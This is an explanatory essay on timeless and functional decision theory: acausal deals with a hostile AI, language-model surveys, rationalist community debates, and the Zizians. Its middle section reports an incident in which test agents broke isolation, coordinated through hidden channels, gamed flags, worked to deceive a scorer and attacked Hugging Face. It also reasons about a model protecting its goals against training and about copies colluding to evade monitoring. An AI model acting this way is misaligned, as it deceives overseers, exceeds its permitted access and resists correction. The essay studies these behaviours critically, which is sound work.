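A hostile AI that took over the real world couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Let *s* be the probability that it is. Sparing people costs it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated, so an AI that values planets equally should spare them when

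10*s* > 1 − *s*

or when *s* is above 1/11, about 9%. It must rewrite itself early, while it still can't tell the difference. Later it would see that its world was real and change its mind if it hadn't already bound itself, as Ulysses did.

An AI that uses causal decision theory (CDT) can follow this reasoning, because if it is in a simulation, sparing people causes the simulators to reward it. Matolcsi regards the plan as basically the same as acausal trade but prefers to describe it in terms of simulations, partly because the first AI to take over might reason roughly as CDT recommends.

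The plan removes the need for a logical decision theory in the AI but creates a need for something similar in the human survivors. By the time anyone could run the simulations, the survivors would already be safe. Giving away planets would not cause any other world to be saved, just as paying Omega after the coin has landed tails doesn't cause it to pay out for heads. They would have to give the planets away because the deal looked good before they knew which world they were in, or because they had promised.

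Matolcsi wanted to commit now because he feared that his future self, after a million years of safety, would find better uses for the planets. In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, Wei Dai compared this to a child vowing to spend any future riches on comic books, a vow the adult will ignore unless he still agrees with it. Matolcsi thought that a rich adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise if it cost him only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai also wrote that he no longer fully endorsed UDT, although he still preferred it to any other specific approach he knew. Another commenter advised people to promise only to think carefully about the plan when the time came, because acausal trade could turn out to be dangerous.

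Soares thought that rescue depended on whether the survivors had enough resources to trade for it, and that the number of simulations made no difference. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success might mean that a fifth of the possible futures go well, or that there is a 20% chance that nearly all of them go well and an 80% chance that nearly all of them go badly. In the second case, if things go badly, there will be hardly any survivors to rescue the rest. Soares estimated that if success required 75 quantum coin tosses to come up right, the survivors would struggle to obtain even a single star for the others by trading everything they had.

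Matolcsi replied that one could start counting 200 years ago, when more futures were open, which makes it more likely that somebody succeeds. However, Soares pointed out that more distantly related rescuers have more doomed worlds to choose between. People who care about saving their own friends may care less about strangers in a history that split from theirs in 1824.

The AI researcher Lucius Bushnaq suggested that a victorious AI might run its own simulations to reassure its younger self that betraying humanity was safe. If humanity had only a small chance of winning, the AI would have far more resources for this than the human survivors would. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources and that most would go to the reward. Some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, but an AI that valued all planets equally would not, so he thought it would have trouble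 offering more than they would.

These are arguments for hope. If logical decision theories turned out to be confused, some of that hope would be lost, but the main case for AI risk would be unaffected, contrary to what critics of TDT might expect. The most modest hope needs no special theory, because it involves only an ordinary sale between parties who have met. Soares allowed that an AI might record human minds before destroying their bodies, in case it later met friendly aliens willing to buy the recordings.

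### How AI models decide

Most of these arguments are about machines that nobody has built. Current models provide some evidence about how AI systems make choices, though it is easy to infer too much about decision theory from it.

The most direct way to find out how AI models view decision theories is to ask them. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper, Kodama and colleagues, 2024) tested models from several companies on questions whose answers decision theorists agree on, and also asked them about matters that decision theorists dispute. The models' attitudes varied a good deal, but those that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory (EDT).

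Causal reasoning doesn't explain why a model would recommend taking one box. But EDT gives the same advice as TDT in Newcomb's problem, so the result isn't evidence for TDT in particular. Distinguishing the two theories requires a case like the chewing gum problem or XOR blackmail. The models had also learned from human writing, which includes decades of argument over these puzzles, and a model can repeat a good argument for one-boxing without acting on it in other situations. The tested models are now well behind the best available, so the pattern may not have lasted.

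A much larger piece of evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

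Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of an oversight. One of these agents noticed that it could create folders in a shared store of software and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated. Hundreds of them joined projects to deceive this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

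Many of the agents were instances of the same model, and some called others with the same task their "exact duplicates". Their situation resembled the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. They cooperated after finding a communication channel, which they used to share discoveries, assign work and ask for favours, rather than cooperating silently on the assumption that their copies would think alike. This fits Oesterheld's view that correlated decision-making seldom matters on Earth.

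METR found a few agents that traded help. One offered to run a process to help another agent's project, provided the other did the same for it. Each wanted the work to continue if its own run crashed. An agent that follows causal decision theory can make this kind of deal when it expects its help to be returned.

Other agents took risks for the group. Some volunteered to disable the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version. If the experiment failed, they would almost certainly fail their own tasks. An organiser sometimes sent recruiters to find agents with little of their budget left and pressure them. One recruiter used a causal argument, telling an agent that its sacrifice would help hundreds of others and that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen its flag and the scorer would disqualify it anyway.

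An agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scorer behaved. An agent known as 49903 realised that it could leave behind a "trip-wire", a small program that would report to the message board when the scorer opened the flag file. The trip-wire could benefit only the agents still running, and if it malfunctioned, it could ruin the submission of the agent that had set it up.

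A selfish causal agent would not have left a trip-wire. A selfish agent following UDT might have, because a general policy of leaving them would have given it useful reports from earlier agents. Altruism is a simpler explanation, since an agent that cares even slightly about its peers has a causal reason to send them information. In METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, one agent called the act altruistic. METR also found that agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face believed the research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

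When its turn came, 49903 prepared a more ambitious trip-wire, then deleted it minutes before submitting. It judged that the experiment might have more than a 20% chance of spoiling its task, while the method it was testing would help only in the remaining 5% or so of cases. 49903 weighed the effects of its own act, but an agent reasoning in Hofstadter's way would also have considered what would happen if every agent in its position backed out.

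The agents' similarity did affect their behavior. They often understood messages from one another that had too little context for an outsider to follow, perhaps because they were the same or similar models doing similar work. At least two separately started message boards, about five hours apart, and two separately thought of giving agents their own mailboxes. These are plausible examples of logical correlation, since similar programs facing similar problems produced the same output. But TDT requires an agent to consider this correlation when it chooses, and these matching ideas don't show that any of the agents did.

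Similarity didn't make the agents trust each other completely, either. One agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically so others could check who sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. Agents also argued over shared files and ignored one another's instructions to wait. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when it heard none.

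METR's investigators had to use AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the record, and a small part of it was missing, so they may have overlooked other motives. On the available evidence, though, communication and a willingness to help are enough to explain the cooperation without TDT. This is worrying because it means that AI agents can already organise against their operators' wishes on a large scale without a sophisticated theory of choice, as long as they have somewhere to leave messages.

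Researchers could separate these explanations by putting two instances of a model in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with separate scores and no way to communicate, and varying whether each believes the other is a copy. A model that reasons from logical correlation should cooperate more often with a copy. A merely friendly model might do that too, so the researchers could then tell one instance what the other had already chosen. Friendliness would still give that instance a reason to cooperate, but its choice would no longer be evidence about the other's.

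A model in training might also consider how its actions will shape later versions, and act to protect its goals. Training adjusts a model according to what it does, so its present behaviour causally affects what later versions are like. An agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about what those versions do therefore has a reason to take this effect into account, even though doing so resembles bargaining with its successors.

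A logical decision theory might still make a model protect its goals during training more often. Suppose a model would lose 1 unit of reward in the present training episode by protecting a goal, that it values the goal's survival at 1,000, and that its action in one episode raises the chance of survival by one in a million. Under CDT the benefit is worth 0.001, so the model doesn't protect the goal. But suppose 10,000 episodes run the same computation and their effects add up. A model that follows TDT, and counts only the reward lost in its own episode, would value the benefit at 10 and protect the goal. Developers who rely on each episode having a tiny effect would want to know whether a model counts all the episodes together.

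## Tool, habit or creed: the theory in community life, 2010 to 2026

Some members of the rationalist community use reasoning from timeless decision theory in their own lives. They keep promises and refuse to give in to threats because they want to be the kind of agent who does so, and they ask what would happen if everyone who reasons as they do made the same choice. They now usually call this reasoning functional decision theory (FDT). It applies more directly to AI models, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model and so has reason to care whether each copy takes the others into account.

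### Choosing for everyone like you

Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on AI safety, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. People often tell him that someone worried about AI shouldn't invest in it. In a LessWrong discussion, he accepted this criticism as fair "from the FDT perspective" and mentioned that Wei Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

Dai, who proposed UDT, replied that he did not endorse using FDT or UDT here. He said he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and mostly relied on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His reasons for declining did not depend on what anyone else decided: he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in the company's favour.

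Tallinn apologised and explained that he used "FDT" casually, to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts and asking how they would apply to people in his "reference class". Dai suspected that, if anyone worked out the mathematics, this class would usually contain little more than the person's own copies in other universes. Even people who agree about a lot differ in their attitudes to risk, their ethics and their expectations about AI. Another commenter thought a version of FDT that allowed for degrees of similarity would give the results people intuitively expect. Nobody can check this yet, because FDT has no agreed measure of how similar two ways of deciding are.

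Even a broad reference class might not have changed the advice. Tallinn believed that Anthropic could have raised the same money from venture capitalists. If he was right and every investor who reasoned like him had declined, the company would have had just as much money and those investors would have had less to spend on safety. One critic in the discussion thought Anthropic would have had a harder time starting without these investors and the goodwill of the community around them. Decision theory can't settle this disagreement about how start-ups raise money.

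A third commenter pointed out that if someone cooperates only because she believes in FDT, her choice is no evidence of what people who have never heard of it will do. Suppose a town of 10,000 households has a drought. Saving water costs a household $20 and is worth one cent to every household, including itself. A selfish household that follows FDT should save only if at least 2,000 households reason the same way and so make the same choice. If just 100 do, each gets $1 back for its $20, so none of them should bother. But each household that saves does the town $100 worth of good, so anyone who cares about her neighbours as much as herself will save water whatever the others do.

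### Promises and threats

The theory can also give weaker support for keeping promises than ordinary morality does. Suppose a loan of $100 is worth $120 to a borrower who will never see the lender again and would feel no guilt about keeping the money. A borrower who repays gains $20, while one who keeps the money gains $120. Being a repayer is better only if the lender is more than six times as likely to lend to repayers as to cheats. If she lends to 90% of repayers, she has to turn away more than 85% of cheats. Few people can read strangers that well, so a selfish borrower who relied on FDT alone should often plan to cheat.

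The answer is different for the hitchhiker in the desert because his life is worth a thousand times the fare. He should be someone who pays even if the driver is barely better than chance at spotting people who won't.

Most loans between people differ from both cases. The borrower expects to need help again, other people will hear if she doesn't pay, and the lender may be able to sue. These are effects of her choice, so they count under CDT. Many people also repay because they promised to. FDT adds a reason only if nobody will find out, the borrower doesn't care about keeping her promise, and the lender can predict her well.

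Reputation also explains most everyday refusals to give in to threats. A parent who buys sweets to end a tantrum will probably face more tantrums, and a shopkeeper who pays a blackmailer may hear from him again. But a mugger who threatens every passer-by hasn't picked his victims by predicting who will hand over their money, so refusing him does nothing to prevent the threat. Under CDT, EDT and FDT, someone who values her life more than her wallet should hand over the wallet.

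Never giving in to threats may still be a good habit. Someone who decides each case afresh can talk herself into giving in, and other people can recognise a firm refusal more easily than a calculation. But this is a reason to have a reputation for refusing, which an agent following causal decision theory would want too.

Studying cooperation doesn't necessarily make people cooperative, either. A participant in another LessWrong discussion recalled the researcher Andrew Critch complaining in 2022 that two copies of MIRI wouldn't even cooperate with each other. The participant agreed that MIRI had been uncooperative in its earlier years, when it kept its research private and didn't trust anyone else to build superintelligent AI. Critch's complaint was a jibe rather than a measurement, but it was pointed because MIRI's own researchers had helped show how two programs could cooperate.

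### What the surveys show

LessWrong's 2012 survey, which drew 1,195 responses, included a question about Newcomb's problem. The figures for philosophers come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 PhilPapers survey, and those for specialists in decision theory come from a LessWrong post about that survey, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

| | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who chose a side |
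|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong users, 2012 | 61% | 7% | 90% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 31% | 39% | 44% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 21% | 73% | 22% |

The last column gives the fairest comparison. The LessWrong percentages include the 20% of people who left the question blank, while the figures for philosophers exclude anyone who skipped it or didn't know the problem well enough. Only 48 decision theorists answered, but their preference for two boxes is too strong to be due to chance.

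LessWrong users and decision theorists clearly disagree, but this doesn't show that the users had adopted TDT. EDT also recommends taking one box, and many people who have never studied any of these theories choose to do so. About 65% of participants in an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky took one box, as did about 74% and 90% in two other sets of data. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, philosophy students split almost evenly, with 18% choosing one box, 16% choosing two, and the rest giving some other answer. Philosophers may come to prefer two boxes as they learn the arguments for taking both, or students who already prefer two boxes may be more likely to stay in the field. Similarly, people on LessWrong might have learned their answer there or arrived with it.

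Virtue ethicists, who judge actions by the character they express, also lean slightly towards one box. In the comments on *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a reader counted 112 for one box and 100 for two. One commenter suggested that virtue ethicists think about being "the kind of person who" acts in a certain way, which matters when someone else is predicting you. Another suggested that taking the second box is greedy. If the first explanation is right, people can get some of what TDT offers from virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle.

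The 2012 respondents also answered a question about the "true prisoner's dilemma", Yudkowsky's name for a version in which neither player cares about the other. Of those who answered, 341 would defect, 316 would cooperate and 297 weren't sure. If the community had simply learned that rationalists cooperate, many more would have chosen to cooperate. Under TDT the right answer depends on whether the other player reasons in the same way, so being unsure is sensible. But it may also be that many users knew the approved answer to Newcomb's problem and couldn't extend the reasoning behind it. The two questions alone can't distinguish these explanations.

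In the 2012 survey, most of the people who gave Yudkowsky's answer to the puzzle, taking one box, did not share his ranking of the dangers. Only 160 respondents chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100, compared with 272 who chose an engineered pandemic. Even if all 160 were one-boxers, the other 566 of the 726 one-boxers named something else or gave no answer.

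These figures are old, and the community has changed since. About three-quarters of respondents to a similar survey in 2023 had found the community within the previous ten years. More members may worry about AI now, and their views on Newcomb's problem may also differ.

### The charge of ideology

Some respondents to the 2012 survey described LessWrong as an "EY cult", after Yudkowsky's initials, or a "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter". (Yudkowsky had written a popular Harry Potter fan fiction.) They may have been joking, but others have made the charge seriously. If the charge is true of TDT, people hold the theory because it came with the rest of Yudkowsky's outlook, and would keep holding it even if the arguments for it failed.

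Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter, was working on a book about the community in 2025. He told Zack Davis, a longtime member, that he could "recognize what someone is going to do based on their proximity to that ideology". Davis thought this was legitimate for a reporter to investigate, but he objected to Metz's comparison between religion and belief in the singularity, a future in which AI transforms the world. He thought people had accepted the ideas because they seemed literally true, not because they were comforting, and that an idea's resemblance to religion doesn't show whether it is correct.

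Davis is right that the resemblance can't refute an idea. But people can sincerely believe an idea and still have picked it up from their friends without examining it. Michael Vassar, who once ran the Singularity Institute, was harsher than Metz. He said the community had stopped thinking because "They got respectable and it turned out thinking wasn't respectable."

These complaints were about the community in general. Three kinds of evidence would support the charge against TDT and its successors in particular: people believing in the theory without knowing its flaws, using it to decide whose opinions count, and refusing to change it in response to criticism.

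There is little evidence about how much believers know. The 2012 survey didn't cover people's reasons, and 86 respondents said they didn't understand Newcomb's problem. A better survey would also include the chewing-gum case and have one-boxers explain any difference between their two answers. Someone who knows only that rationalists take one box will have trouble explaining why to chew the gum. The survey could then include a question about what remains unsolved, since anyone who has studied FDT should know that nobody has a general method for finding what depends on an agent's algorithm. Tallinn used the name loosely, but he readily admitted it when Dai objected.

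There is better evidence that people have used the theory as a badge. In a LessWrong argument about how far to trust philosophers on free will, one user asked why the opinions of philosophers who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem deserved much weight. Another replied that most decision theorists take both, and hinted that people who know little about a subject tend to overrate themselves.

The LessWrong post about the 2020 survey calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and ranks other fields of philosophy by their answers to Newcomb's problem. Only two of those fields, ancient philosophy (17 respondents) and aesthetics (14), favoured taking one box. The author guesses that people in some of the better-scoring fields were smart enough to see through bad arguments. Judging philosophers' ability by whether they agree with the author is a poor way to test whether the author's conclusion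 is right.

However, the author admits to being confused by the pattern and reports a result that counts against a popular rationalist explanation, that people take two boxes because they identify with their bodies and not with the algorithms they run. 67% of the decision theorists favoured a psychological view of personal identity, compared with 44% of philosophers overall. The post also praises decision theorists for their answers about whether someone could survive having her mind uploaded to a computer, which suggests that the author wasn't only trying to discredit them.

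The weakest part of the charge is the claim that the community resists criticism. Yudkowsky listed TDT's unsolved problems before he published the theory, and he later adopted Dai's idea of not updating on observations and renamed the revised theory. A LessWrong user who takes one box in Newcomb's problem wrote that expert opposition to that answer was a reason to re-examine it. Some of the sharpest criticism has appeared on the forum itself, including MacAskill's bomb case and Jessica Taylor's argument in October 2026 that FDT is ill-defined. The ban on discussing Roko's basilisk, which ended in 2015, is the obvious exception.

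A critic could reply that all the revisions kept the original answers to Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, and that people can revise the details of a belief for years to avoid giving up the part they care about. That is fair, but philosophers also reject theories that give what they consider the wrong answers, as Schwarz does when he calls FDT's advice insane. Dai's example is harder to reconcile with a creed. He invented UDT but no longer fully endorses it, and he advises people not to use it for ordinary decisions.

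### Dai's criticism of Yudkowsky's influence

Dai has also argued that Yudkowsky left AI safety with three harmful beliefs that persist today:

1. The main plan should be to race to build a friendly AI before someone builds an unfriendly one.
2. Metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, is a solved problem. People can put off the question of values but must solve decision theory, so it is the most important open philosophical problem in AI safety.
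3. Academic philosophers aren't very good at their jobs, but the problems aren't that hard, so alignment researchers can solve them while trying to build safe AI.

Dai said he had argued against the first belief from the beginning and somewhat against the others, but "perhaps not hard enough because I personally benefitted from them". He already had ideas about decision theory, and Yudkowsky's followers treated them as centrally important. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky was now trying hard to change the first belief, and he wanted others to do more about the second and third.

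The third belief is the most likely to turn a theory into a creed, because anyone who holds it has an excuse to ignore experts who disagree. Dai agreed that academic philosophy has serious faults, but he concluded that humanity wasn't ready for advanced AI, not that amateurs should improvise. He compared AI companies that employ hardly any professional philosophers to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists.

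The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy strongly disagreed. She argued that philosophers had lacked the right tools and that theoretical computer science had made the problems tractable. She also rejected Dai's division between metaethics and decision theory, because she thought a theory of agents has to explain values, beliefs and choices together. She warned against dismissing puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, but equally against doubting every half-formed idea so much that nobody makes progress. Another commenter thought that turning such questions into formal exercises would remove everything that made people care about them.

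The work on programs that read each other's code supports Kosoy's view, since it gave an exact answer to a previously vague question. But the same methods haven't produced a definition of logical counterfactuals. Most decision theorists also already use mathematics, so their dispute with LessWrong isn't simply between people with formal tools and people without them.

In a separate discussion, Dai called it "such a fluke" that decision theory, and UDT in particular, had become a central concern in AI safety. He saw little interest in the subject at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where Yudkowsky had less influence, and little interest in UDT among academic philosophers. He recalled that Yudkowsky had held back TDT to test whether others were good enough at philosophy to work on friendly AI. Yudkowsky dropped hints and had people at the Singularity Institute try to reconstruct the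 theory, but Dai said none of them got very close before he posted UDT. Dai had never questioned the standard view that it is rational to take both boxes.

Wolfgang Spohn reached TDT's central idea independently, so the fluke may have been the belief that people had to solve decision theory before they could build AI safely. One AI safety researcher replied to Dai that many ideas like FDT would have become popular anyway once people thought about digital minds. He said decision theory came up fairly often in his conversations with safety staff at leading AI companies, usually when they discussed whether instances of a model might collude to evade monitoring. Dai thought this interest was more peripheral than Yudkowsky's, and he seems to be right, because the staff wanted to predict what particular models would do, which doesn't require a finished theory of rational choice.

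*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that the language model Kimi K2.6 became more favourable to CDT after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. The researchers think that more powerful models' attitudes to decision theory could be extremely important, and want to measure the effect in more realistic settings. They also found that the training might slightly lower models' opinion of LessWrong. In response to a question that mentioned the forum's usual answer to Newcomb's problem, a model called the forum's users "wannabe rationalists" and amateurs, which is as weak an argument as dismissing philosophers because they take two boxes.

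### The Zizians

Some discussions of TDT bring up the Zizians, a small group that authorities have linked to six deaths in the United States since 2022. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* describes them as young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. The dead are a member killed during an attack on a California landlord; the landlord; member Michelle Zajko's parents; and a member and a US Border Patrol agent who died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025. Authorities call Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, the group's apparent leader.

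The main cases stand as follows:

- **LaSota** faces no charges over any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of illegally possessing firearms and ammunition. According to Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* ("Jack 'Ziz' LaSota claims to be suffering abuse in prison"), she asked a judge on 12 November to let her represent herself.
- **Zajko** has faced charges over the 2022 killing of her parents since June 2026. Authorities don't believe that she acted alone, as reported by Ramer, in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*.
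- **Teresa Youngblut** has pleaded not guilty to murder over the Vermont shootout. In January 2026 prosecutors were seeking the death penalty.
- **In California**, two members were awaiting trial in January over the attack on the landlord, and prosecutors had charged another person with killing him.

The Independent's account doesn't mention TDT or any other decision theory, and the charges don't depend on one. If a member had used the theory to justify never yielding to a threat, that would be evidence of how the person reasoned, but not evidence that the theory caused a killing. Logical decision theories can recommend retaliation when others foresee it and are deterred, as ordinary deterrence policies can. But they take an agent's values as given, so they don't determine who her enemies are or how much other people's lives are worth.
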